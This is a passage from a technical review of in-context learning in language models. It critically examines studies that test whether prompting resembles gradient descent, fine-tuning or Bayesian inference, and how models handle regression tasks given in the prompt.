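| Variation among tasks | covariance of the weight vectors | none; translation and arithmetic are not vectors in a common space |
| Correlation between inputs | chosen by the researchers | measurable between token vectors, but it can extend over a whole document |

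Raventós and colleagues acknowledge the problem with counting tasks. They suggest only that moderate diversity may be enough for language models to solve tasks that differ a lot from their training text.

Regression requires more demonstrations as the input dimension grows, yet a language model needs only three in the prompt about capitals. Three are far too few to fit a regression on the model's token vectors, which have thousands of entries. So either the demonstrations determine only a few unknowns, or they mainly indicate which known task to perform.

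### What in text produces in-context learning

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for properties of natural data that lead to in-context learning in models not explicitly trained for it. They trained transformers on sequences of labelled images and varied how often each class appeared. In-context learning emerged when the data were bursty (items appeared in clusters rather than evenly over time) and included many rare classes. It was stronger when the same item could have different labels in different sequences.

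Text has all of these properties. A minor character's surname may appear two hundred times in one novel and hardly anywhere else, so the earlier pages contain much more information about the name than the model's weights do. Using a new weight vector in each regression prompt has a similar effect, because the useful information is again in the context.

In these experiments, models that learned to use the context often failed to store the classes in their weights, and vice versa. A single model could do both when class frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few classes are very common and most are rare, as is true of words in text. However, a model can solve this kind of task by finding the matching item in the context and copying its label, which is much simpler than fitting a function to the examples. The results therefore explain why text encourages models to use their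 context, but provide little evidence that they do so by gradient descent.

A different theory starts from the fact that documents are coherent. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assumed that every document has a hidden concept, such as its topic and format, which affects all of its text. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept θ from what it has read so far. Its ideal prediction is

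$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(\text{next} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) .$$

Demonstrations that share a concept make that concept more probable, so the model continues the text in line with it. "An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" proves that this can work for a simple class of artificial languages, even though a list of demonstrations looks different from the training documents.

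The memoriser in regression is a special case of this formula in which the concepts are the training vectors. Raventós and colleagues therefore treat their results with few tasks as support for the theory, and their results above the threshold as a case it cannot fully explain. Nobody knows whether text falls above or below such a threshold.

The two accounts also differ on architecture. Chan and colleagues found that their naturalistic data produced in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time. Xie's group observed it in both. Copying from context and inferring a document's concept may place different demands on a network, so "in-context learning" may cover more than one skill.

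In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched real training text for pairs of phrases that follow a similar template within the same stretch of text, such as an almanac's statements of the capitals of different countries. They detected these pairs by checking whether training on one phrase made the other easier to predict. Removing these pairs reduced accuracy on in-context tasks by 51 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for removing text at random. The drop persisted when they set aside plain repetitions of the same words.

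The two training objectives partly overlap, because some passages of ordinary text resemble a prompt with demonstrations, and a model can predict them better by using the earlier examples. But these passages need not teach a model to infer new rules. A reader of an almanac, for example, could complete most of its entries from general knowledge after recognising the template.

### What language models use demonstrations for

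Changing the labels in the demonstrations tests whether a model uses them to infer a rule. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones in classification and multiple-choice tasks. Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy usually fell by no more than about five percentage points. The models depended more on the set of possible labels, the kind of text in the inputs and the format of the prompt.

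On a regression prompt, any method that fits the demonstrations would respond to a rearrangement of their outputs. For example, the pairs (1, 3), (2, 6) and (4, 12) follow y = 3x, so least squares with no intercept predicts 15 for the query 5. If the outputs are rearranged to give (1, 12), (2, 3) and (4, 6), it finds a slope of 2 and predicts 10.

The experiment shows that the models could do these tasks largely without the information in the labels. It doesn't rule out gradient descent in language models, because a learner that starts from a good initial guess and takes a small step will also change its answers very little when the labels are wrong. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels consistently, so that positive reviews counted as negative. Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, but the largest often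 followed the reversed labels. Random labels contain no alternative rule to follow, which may be why models fall back on the familiar task.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured the two uses of demonstrations separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. With random labels, a model can only recognise the task. When arbitrary symbols replace meaningful labels, it has to learn from the demonstrations which symbol belongs to which class. They compared these conditions in GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. Task recognition did better than guessing but did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations, whereas task learning improved with both.

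All these models are several generations old, and the trend with size suggests that newer ones may rely more on task learning. Random labels had little effect on GPT-3, but they may affect current models more.

Task learning in these tests is also easier than it sounds. Suppose the prompt labels positive reviews "lemon" and negative ones "chair". A model that already recognises sentiment only has to learn which of the two words means positive. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) similarly propose, in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context? The Structured Task Hypothesis*, that models combine tasks they already know. Their text classification experiments favour this view and provide counterexamples to two others: that models only select a known task, and that they apply a general learning algorithm acquired in pretraining. If this is right, success on an unfamiliar task is not enough to show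 that a model runs a general procedure such as gradient descent.

Regression prompts in the core toy experiments give a model no opportunity for recognition or combination. Every prompt contains a linear function, so the model doesn't need to identify the kind of task, and every weight vector is new, so it has no stored answer to recall. Recall helps only if weight vectors repeat, as they did in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues. *High-Dimensional Statistics* distinguishes retrieval, which handles new prompts from old tasks, from "true" in-context learning, which handles new tasks. Gradient descent on the demonstrations may explain the second ability, but it doesn't explain how a model recognises that the task is to name capital cities.

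## Do pretrained language models respond to examples as gradient descent would?

Researchers have compared giving a language model examples in the prompt with fine-tuning it on the same examples. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a new task by gradient descent. If in-context learning is a kind of implicit fine-tuning, the two methods should change the model in similar ways. These experiments test the toy result less directly, because gradient descent in that result acts only on the implicit model, not on the weights of the model that contains it.

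### Similar changes in attention

Dai and colleagues supported their dual form of attention with experiments on two GPT-style models from the fairseq project, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They used six text classification datasets, which covered the sentiment of film reviews (SST2, SST5 and MR), whether a sentence is subjective (Subj), the topic of a news item (AGNews), and whether one statement follows from another (CB). Each prompt had up to 32 demonstrations, and their restricted form of fine-tuning made one pass through the same demonstrations.

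Of the untuned model's errors that fine-tuning corrected, in-context learning also corrected 86 per cent in the smaller model and 89 per cent in the larger one. But in-context learning was right on about 76 per cent of all queries, averaged over the datasets, so a good part of this overlap would occur by chance. On SST2, for example, in-context learning in the smaller model corrected 92 per cent of the errors that fine-tuning corrected, and was right on 93 per cent of all queries.

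Dai and colleagues also compared the effects of prompting and fine-tuning inside the network. For the last token of each query, they measured how each method changed the output of every attention layer. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two changes, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, against zero for random changes. In the smaller model, the attention map with prompting (the attention scores from the last token to the other tokens of the query) had a similarity of 0.44 with the fine-tuned model's map and 0.34 with the original model's. The two methods also ranked the demonstration tokens in a somewhat similar order, with rank correlations of about 0.2.

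These figures are all positive but far from equivalence. A cosine of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees. Accuracy also differed, averaging 55 per cent in the smaller model without demonstrations, 64 per cent after fine-tuning and 76 per cent with demonstrations in the prompt. On SST5, none of the 36 learning rates the researchers first tried improved on the untuned model, and they found one that did only after a finer search.

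### Untrained networks as a control

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the two attention comparisons on the 1.3-billion-parameter model in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. They found a problem with how the original study measured changes in attention outputs: it scaled every output to length one before subtracting.

Let z be the output without demonstrations, and suppose that the prompt adds a random vector r to it and fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector r′. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to one another. If r and r′ are each √3 times as long as z, then z + r and z + r′ are both twice as long as z. After scaling, the change due to the prompt is

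$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert} - \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert},$$

and the change due to fine-tuning is the same with r′ in place of r. Both now contain −z, which gives them a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot 2\lVert z\rVert} = \frac14 ,$$

although r and r′ have nothing in common. Unscaled, the similarity would be zero.

This artefact grows with the size of the changes. If r and r′ are s times as long as z, the same calculation gives $\frac12\big(1 - 1/\sqrt{1+s^2}\big)$. That is 0.15 for s = 1 and nearly zero for s = 0.1, so the derivation alone doesn't show that the original result was spurious. In the actual model, leaving out the scaling reduced the average similarity from 0.19 to 0.10, so the artefact accounted for nearly half of it.

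The original measure for attention maps has a different weakness. It compares the maps themselves, which are similar partly because both come from the same pretrained model. Deutch and colleagues instead compared the changes in the maps.

They then ran both corrected measures on networks that cannot learn in context. One had random weights throughout. The other kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output) and the trained normalisation layers, with random weights elsewhere. They did not include AGNews in this comparison.

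| Similarity between prompting and fine-tuning | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs: trained model | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention outputs: only embeddings and normalisation trained | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Attention outputs: no training | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention maps: trained model | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
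| Attention maps: only embeddings and normalisation trained | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Attention maps: no training | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the random networks matched or exceeded the trained model's similarity on every dataset except CB, so a similarity of this size is not evidence of a learned algorithm. It may arise because prompting and fine-tuning pass the same words through the same matrices, which could push the outputs in related directions whatever the matrices contain.

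The results for attention maps are weaker evidence against Dai and colleagues' claim. The trained model clearly scores highest on SST2, SST5 and Subj, and its average over the five datasets is 0.22, against 0.15 for the fully random network. Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models have higher similarity scores than trained ones, but this is true only of attention outputs.

They also call the result strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning of the model itself. The control seems only to remove most of the evidence for that claim. If a random network scores as high as a trained one, we can't use the measure to determine what the trained one has learned. The evidence against the claim is the low scores, since two equivalent procedures would score close to 1.

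### Layer causality

The structure of the model also gives reason to doubt that a forward pass could reproduce fine-tuning. A prompt can change the output of an attention layer only through the layers below it, a restriction Deutch and colleagues call layer causality. In fine-tuning, the change to each layer also depends on the layers above, because the gradient passes back through them.

A network with two weights shows the conflict. It multiplies its input by $w_1$ and the result by $w_2$, and its only training example has input 1 and target 2. If both weights are 1, the output is 1, and gradient descent raises $w_1$ to bring the output closer to 2. If $w_2$ is −1 instead, the output is −1, and gradient descent lowers $w_1$. The right change to the first layer therefore depends on the second layer, but in a forward pass the first layer produces the same output in both cases.

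Pretraining could reduce this conflict, since it adjusts all the layers together and the lower layers may come to compute what the upper layers usually use. But a lower layer still has no access to the full network's error on a particular demonstration.

To test whether layer causality explains the low scores, Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent that respects it. For each layer, they skip the layers above and pass its output straight to the model's final normalisation and output matrix to predict the next token. They then calculate the loss and update only that layer. The average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for changes in attention outputs, and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention maps. Both scores rose on every dataset except AGNews, where both fell.

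On the attention maps, layer-causal gradient descent also beat both random networks on all five datasets where a comparison was possible. On the attention outputs, the random network with trained embeddings still scored higher on MR and Subj. However, these baselines used ordinary gradient descent and might also score higher with the layer-causal version. The new method makes larger updates, which Deutch and colleagues say could account for some of the gain. They describe their results as mixed, which seems fair because the better method still scores 0.17 and 0.34.

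The toy mechanism is compatible with layer causality. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each layer works on the errors that earlier layers have written into the tokens, so it does not depend on later layers.

### Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the same demonstrations

Shen and colleagues compared outputs rather than internal changes. They prompted their main model, LLaMA-7B, with 1, 2, 4 or 8 demonstrations from AGNews, CB, SST-2 or RTE (another dataset about whether one statement follows from another). They also fine-tuned it on the same demonstrations for 200 passes at each of four learning rates, calculating the loss on the labels alone.

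They used three measures. Accuracy was the share of queries for which the correct label was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. Token overlap was the share of the ten most probable tokens that two models had in common. The third measure also accounted for how similar the shared tokens' probabilities were.

Prompting and fine-tuning differed on all three. In most datasets and set-ups, in-context learning was more accurate and gained more from extra demonstrations. Reordering the demonstrations in a prompt also changed the outputs less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. With one demonstration, some version of fine-tuning roughly matched the accuracy of in-context learning on each dataset, but the version differed each time and the output probabilities still didn't match. Tests on GPT2-XL, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which date from 2019 to 2021, showed a gap of about the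 same size.

Fine-tuning needed far more data than in-context learning. Going from 8 to 512 examples raised fine-tuning's accuracy from 42 to 69 per cent on AGNews, from 39 to 72 on CB, from 49 to 75 on SST-2 and from 36 to 65 on RTE. Shen and colleagues describe the higher figures as comparable to in-context learning with fewer demonstrations. They suggest that the prompt helps the model recognise a task it has already learned. LLaMA's context window was too short to hold all 512 examples.

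The accuracies for eight examples are so low that they may partly measure something other than performance on the task. RTE has two possible answers, so guessing between them would be right about half the time, yet fine-tuning reached only 36 per cent. The fine-tuned model may sometimes have preferred a word that was not a label, which counts as an error when the model can answer with any word in its vocabulary. The figure for 512 examples on CB is also puzzling, because Deutch and colleagues list only 250 training examples for that dataset.

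A more serious weakness of the overlap measures is that they can be low even between two models trained by gradient descent. On AGNews, Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with one another, using different learning rates and numbers of passes. Apart from early checkpoints, most pairs had little overlap. Low overlap between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one therefore cannot show that in-context learning is a different kind of process from gradient descent. It shows only that the prompted model's outputs did not match those of the particular fine-tuning runs in the study.

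The toy papers describe a smaller implicit model, and Shen and colleagues tried to test that version too. They could not search every subset of LLaMA's weights, so they fine-tuned a single value matrix, taken either from the last four layers or from the middle of the network. The gaps remained. But they were still fine-tuning the transformer itself. In the toy construction, the value matrix stays fixed, and the loss is a squared error on the demonstrations rather than one based on the transformer's final predictions. The result is therefore little evidence about whether LLaMA runs the toy mechanism.

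### Order sensitivity

Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Language models, however, are sensitive to the order of examples in the prompt, so Shen and colleagues argue that in-context learning can't be equivalent to gradient descent on either the whole model or an implicit one.

They measured the effect of order on AGNews, using ten different orders of eight demonstrations. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how much its probability varied between orders, then summed these variations. The total was much larger when the demonstrations were in the prompt than when the model was fine-tuned on them, even with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which process examples in small batches and so depend somewhat on order. The same was true of GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

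Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent becomes sensitive to order if it takes the examples one at a time, as in the comparison by Dai and colleagues. The stochastic runs only partly address this point. Shen and colleagues evaluated them every 20 passes and found that order mattered less as training went on, but Dai and colleagues made only one pass, so the effect of order had no time to fade.

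The argument is weaker still for an implicit model. GPT-style transformers use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. With a mask, even the toy construction becomes sensitive to order once it has two layers. Each layer then updates the target of demonstration j by

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - c\,x_j \sum_{i\le j} x_i y_i ,$$

where c is the learning rate divided by the number of demonstrations. Without the mask, the sum would run over all the demonstrations.

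Take c = 0.1, the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 2), and the query 3. Without the mask, two layers predict 2.7 in either order. With the mask, the prediction is 2.82 if (1, 2) comes first and 2.94 if (2, 2) does. The demonstration in first place corrects its target without knowing about the other, so the second layer starts from different errors. (One layer alone would not be sensitive, because the query comes last and draws on every demonstration equally.)

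Order sensitivity therefore rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent, but a masked transformer could not perform full-batch gradient descent exactly over several layers of this kind anyway. The size of the effect in LLaMA might be more informative, if somebody worked out how much order should matter to a masked gradient-descent learner and compared the two.

### Arguments from LLaMA's weights

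Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA's weights with those in the toy construction. They calculate that, with x and y as vectors of 4,096 entries each, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices should be zero, as should about 75 per cent of those in the value matrix. Far fewer of LLaMA's weights were close to zero.

However, the number of zeros in a matrix depends on the choice of coordinates. With one entry each for x and y, the constructed key and query matrices are both

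$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{which can also take the form}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

if we rotate the token vectors, the keys and the queries by 45 degrees. The second matrix has no zeros, but it produces exactly the same similarity scores from the rotated tokens. Nothing in pretraining would lead a model to keep x in one half of its token vectors and y in the other. Even in fixed coordinates, the construction determines only the products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $PW_V$. A better test would look at properties that survive a rotation, such as the rank of these products.

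GPT-J's ability to learn in context hardly changed between 310,000 and 380,000 steps of pretraining, although its weights kept changing. Shen and colleagues correctly infer that the ability cannot depend on one specific set of weights. But the construction doesn't require a specific set, since it holds for every set of weights with suitable products.

They also object that the projection matrix in the construction contains the factor 1/N, so it would have to change with the number of demonstrations. The trained toy models learn a compromise learning rate instead, and in a real model softmax can do the averaging.

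### What the comparisons rule out

These tests count against a literal reading of implicit fine-tuning. The fairseq models and LLaMA-7B were all more accurate when prompted with a few demonstrations than when fine-tuned on them. Prompting and fine-tuning changed the models' internals in only weakly similar ways, and the changes in attention outputs were no more similar than in a random network. An exact match was already unlikely because of layer causality.

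These studies leave the toy mechanism largely untested, because none of the three groups identified an implicit model in the activations or specified a loss for it. Deutch and colleagues make much the same point when they say that the two literatures use "gradient descent" to mean incompatible things. They suggest comparing in-context learning with gradient descent on a shallow model as future work, and their corrected measures could still be useful for that.

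### Does the model update like a Bayesian?

The main rival account is that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference about a hidden task. The two accounts could both be true, because Bayesian inference specifies what the predictions should be and gradient descent is a way to calculate them.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the Bayesian account using the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen some coin flips and gives a probability for heads on the next one. If it generates more flips and adds them to the prompt, its forecast may rise or fall, but should stay the same on average, because its own samples contain no new information about the coin.

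Take a Bayesian who starts with every bias of the coin equally likely. After three heads in four flips, the probability of another head is 2/3. One more head would raise it to 5/7 and a tail would lower it to 4/7. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac57 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac47 = \tfrac23 .$$

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all released between 2020 and 2023. Each prompt said that the data were independent draws from one distribution, listed the observations, and left the model to continue. The researchers compared 200 continuations with those of a reference Bayesian model.

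With 50 observed flips and 25 generated ones, most models passed, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 generated flips, failures were more common. On numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main experiment, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the reference model in other settings. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a plain-language task about patients with or without a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues suggest that the later GPT models may do worse because OpenAI had also trained them to follow instructions.

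They also checked the models' uncertainty. A Bayesian's uncertainty about the coin should halve when the number of observed flips quadruples. Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's uncertainty fell more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian hypothesis is false for these models. This is convincing for exact Bayesian inference, but the failures on long continuations are weak evidence against an approximate version because, as they acknowledge, small errors accumulate. If a model goes wrong on one flip in a hundred, a continuation of 25 flips contains at least one error 22 per cent of the time, and one of 100 flips 63 per cent of the time. The failures on normal data occurred on shorter continuations and are harder to explain this way.

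A Bayesian model could also fail the test, because the martingale property follows from Bayesian inference only if the model treats the data as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Order matters a great deal in most text, so a model might give some weight to the possibility that the coin was changing, contrary to the prompt. Such a model could violate the property and still be Bayesian about documents in general.

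These failures do not favour gradient descent either. Suppose a learner estimates a coin's chance of heads by moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. This is gradient descent on squared error with a fixed learning rate. If the flips are sampled from the learner's own estimate, the upward and downward moves cancel on average, so it passes the martingale test. But it is not doing Bayesian inference about a coin with a fixed bias, because it gives more weight to recent flips. Starting from 0.5, a head followed by a tail takes it to 0.495, and a tail followed by a head takes it to 0.505. It would fail the check on uncertainty, because it never becomes more certain with more data.

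### Bayesian learning curves

Another test is whether the Bayesian account predicts how performance improves with the number of demonstrations, n. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived such a curve. In its simplest form, the model weighs the correct task against an alternative, and the expected probability of the next correct answer is

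$$\frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn}} .$$

$\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the prior probabilities of the two tasks, and $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities each task gives to a correct answer. $K$ measures how much the model learns from each demonstration. For example, if the correct task has a prior of 0.1 and gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, while the alternative gives it 0.2, then with $K = 1$ the curve starts at 0.26 and rises to 0.38, 0.58, 0.73 and 0.78 over four demonstrations.

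Arora and colleagues fitted this curve to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models from 2024, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They filled most of each model's context window with examples from reasoning benchmarks, personality questions and a safety test. They also fitted two power laws and a logistic function, none of which has a Bayesian derivation. The average errors, relative to the mean probability, were 0.163 for the Bayesian curve, 0.160 for the logistic function, and 0.164 and 0.168 for the power laws. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

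The Bayesian curve extrapolated best in small models trained on an artificial language. When the researchers fitted each curve to the first 5 per cent of the data and predicted the rest, the Bayesian curve's error was 0.049, and the next lowest was 0.062. This favours the Bayesian curve, but these models learned from sequences with a small number of hidden tasks, which is the situation its formula describes.

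Arora and colleagues say they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian, because other curves fit equally well. None of the four curves came from a theory of gradient descent, so the experiment can't distinguish the Bayesian account from the gradient descent one. To tell them apart, someone would have to derive the learning curve of a particular implicit model under gradient descent and find a range of n where it differs clearly from the Bayesian curve.

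## What do language models do with a regression problem in the prompt?

Researchers can also test the toy result by giving the same regression task to a pretrained language model. Different algorithms often give different answers to the same prompt, so a model's predictions are evidence about which algorithm it uses. The table shows a prompt with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, followed by two changes to that prompt.

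| Method | Original prompt | Second output raised from 4 to 5 | All inputs multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 6 | 7.2 | 6 |
| One gradient step with rate 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 150 |
| Nearest neighbour | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Average of the outputs | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |

A single prompt may not distinguish the two methods, since a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.4 also gives 6 in the first column. Their predictions differ in the last column. Text contains numbers of very different sizes, so a language model that used gradient steps would have to rescale the inputs first or adapt its learning rate to each prompt.

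### Linear functions

In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave regression prompts to 12 language models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. For linear functions, each prompt listed 50 examples as text, with inputs rounded to two decimal places, and included an instruction to reply with only a number. The inputs came from a standard normal distribution and the weights from a uniform distribution between 0 and 100.

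In one dataset, only one of the three inputs affected the output. Over 100 runs, Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14, close to linear regression's 0.12. GPT-4's error was 2.26, lower than that of gradient boosting (2.58) and a random forest (5.32), two standard methods that combine many decision trees. All the language models did better than simple rules such as predicting the average output.

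Decision trees approximate a linear function with flat segments, so they are easy to beat on linear data. The toy theory provides a more useful comparison. With three inputs and 50 demonstrations, the best single gradient step leaves 4/54 of the variance unexplained, which here means a mean absolute error of about 10. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 therefore can't have taken just one such step on the raw inputs. Claude's result could come from many gradient steps, a second-order method, or any other way of reaching the least-squares solution.

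Language models do much worse on some other linear problems. *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on functions of ten inputs, with weights between 0 and 1 and a little noise. Always predicting the average output gave a mean absolute error of 1.53, and linear regression on 4,000 examples gave 0.08. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's errors on standard normal inputs with approximate theoretical errors for the two other methods.

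| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Best single gradient step | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.1 | unstable |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

With 20 examples, GPT-4o-mini has almost the same error as a single gradient step, but it does better than the gradient step with 10 examples and far worse with 500, because its error hardly changes with the number of examples. A study that used only 20-example prompts might therefore have reported a match. GPT-4o-mini also does much worse than Garg and colleagues' toy model, even though that model's functions had twice as many inputs.

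It isn't clear why GPT-4o-mini gained nothing from 490 more examples. Vacareanu and colleagues found that GPT-4 continued to improve between 20 and 500 examples, but they used a larger model and numbers with fewer digits. Liu and colleagues wrote each value with 15 digits, which made the prompts very long. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on all 4,000 examples reduced its error to 0.12, so the model can represent the function once its weights are trained on it.

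### A planned comparison with gradient descent

Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, describe a plan to compare a language model directly with the toy algorithms. They would give TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model, random linear tasks with uniformly distributed inputs, and compare its mean squared error with that of one gradient step from zero and of GD++, a gradient descent variant that also transforms the inputs. They would also use sine waves to test the model on nonlinear functions.

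The paper reports no results for TinyLlama, so it provides no evidence for or against gradient descent in language models. Any results would have been limited evidence, because the design uses one small model and compares average errors, which can agree by coincidence, as they do for GPT-4o-mini with 20 examples. TinyLlama may also be too small to do the task at all. In another regression study, the researchers dropped Mistral 7B, which is more than six times as large, because it performed too poorly.

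Chandrupatla and colleagues report results for GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini 2.0 model on a classification task in which each class is a cloud of points around its own centre. Gemini's accuracy was mostly near 0.5 when the clouds overlapped heavily and reached about 0.9 in some settings when they were well separated. Many of the accuracies are multiples of 1/30, so each setting probably had about 30 queries, too few to easily distinguish an accuracy of 0.6 from guessing. Chandrupatla and colleagues did not compare either model with gradient descent.

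### Nonlinear functions and learning curves

Vacareanu and colleagues also used nonlinear functions, including three standard benchmarks by the statistician Jerome Friedman. On the second of these, only linear regression with added polynomial terms did better than Claude 3 Opus. They also designed new functions that were unlikely to be in the training text, such as

$$y = x + 10\sin\Big(\frac{5\pi x}{100}\Big) + 10\cos\Big(\frac{6\pi x}{100}\Big).$$

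On this oscillating function, eight of the ten best methods were language models. An implicit linear model can't follow the oscillations, so gradient descent could explain the result only if it worked on nonlinear features of x. The language models did poorly when the target function was a neural network with random weights. This fits the idea that they are better at functions with a familiar or simple shape, although random networks are also hard to fit for other reasons.

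Vacareanu and colleagues measured how fast the models learned by adding up their errors as the number of examples n increased. The total grows linearly if the error stays constant, like √n if the error falls as 1/√n, and like log n if it falls as 1/n. On the two linear datasets they tracked, log n best fitted the total for Claude 3 Opus, while the best fit for GPT-4 was log n on one and √n on the other. For Mistral 7B, linear growth was the best fit on six of the seven datasets.

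These curves suggest that the stronger models make good use of extra examples, but they don't show which algorithm the models use. On the same two linear datasets, the square root was the best fit for nearest-neighbour prediction, and on one of them it was also the best fit for GPT-4. On the oscillating function, the logarithm was the best fit for Claude, GPT-4, gradient boosting and nearest-neighbour prediction.

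In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on newer models, mainly Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They drew functions of one to four inputs from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel determines how smooth they are. Gaussian process regression with the right kernel is the best possible predictor for such functions, and the Qwen3 models' error generally approached that of this predictor as the number of examples rose towards 49. The two larger models did better than the smallest, but did not differ significantly from each other.

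The models also did much better than nearest-neighbour prediction, but that is a weak baseline here. Akata and colleagues give both the functions and the noise a variance of 0.001. Nearest-neighbour prediction copies one noisy value to predict another, so its expected squared error is at least 0.002, and a model could do as well by always predicting zero.

Akata and colleagues also looked for the kernel under which the models' predictions were most probable. On functions of one input, this was the roughest kernel, even when the functions were smooth. However, when they applied the same method to predictions from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel, it again favoured the roughest one. Rough kernels allow a wide range of answers, so they make most predictions fairly probable. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and a correction for it favoured smoother kernels in some cases. Their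 check shows why researchers who infer an algorithm from predictions should first test their method on a known one.

### What the names of the variables contribute

A toy model receives only numbers, whereas a prompt for a language model can also name the variables. Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, used this to distinguish between learning from the examples in the prompt and retrieving existing knowledge. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on three real datasets: used car prices, medical insurance costs and graduate admission chances. Some prompts named the features, some called them "Feature 1" and so on, and some kept the names but replaced the correct outputs in the examples with random numbers.

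Real names helped most when the prompt had ten examples. With that many, the language models also generally did better than ridge regression and a random forest. With 100 examples, the advantage had largely disappeared. Names barely helped on the admissions data, which concerned students in India and was probably the least familiar to the models. The models predicted worst when the examples had random outputs, and adding more of these examples made the predictions even worse.

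The effect of random outputs differs from what Min and colleagues found in classification, where random labels do little harm. Nafar and colleagues suggest that models in those earlier experiments relied mainly on knowledge of the task. The type of output may matter too. A model that knows what a positive film review looks like can ignore a wrong label, but general knowledge of cars won't give it an exact price.

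The model seems to use the names to form an initial guess. It then needs fewer examples, and the guess matters less as examples accumulate. Both gradient descent from informed starting weights and Bayesian inference with a prior would produce this pattern.

Descriptions of the function can have a similar effect. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave GPT, Llama and Qwen models a few points from functions of one variable and asked for predictions without written reasoning. Naming the correct family of functions, such as quadratic or logistic, improved the predictions, and naming a wrong family made them worse. The predictions also reflected assumptions that were not in the prompt. Given two points from a bell-shaped curve, GPT-4o often placed them on opposite sides of the peak.

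Changes to the prompt that add no information about the function also affect a model's error. When Liu and colleagues renamed the variables from "X0" and "X1" to "First_Variable" and "Second_Variable", GPT-4o-mini's error with ten examples changed by 26 per cent for normally distributed inputs and by 82 per cent for exponentially distributed ones. Reversing the order of the ten examples changed the error by 34 per cent for normally distributed inputs.

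Attention scores from an open model partly explain these results. The model gave more weight to the first and last examples than to those in the middle. The causal mask could also make a model sensitive to order, but not to names.

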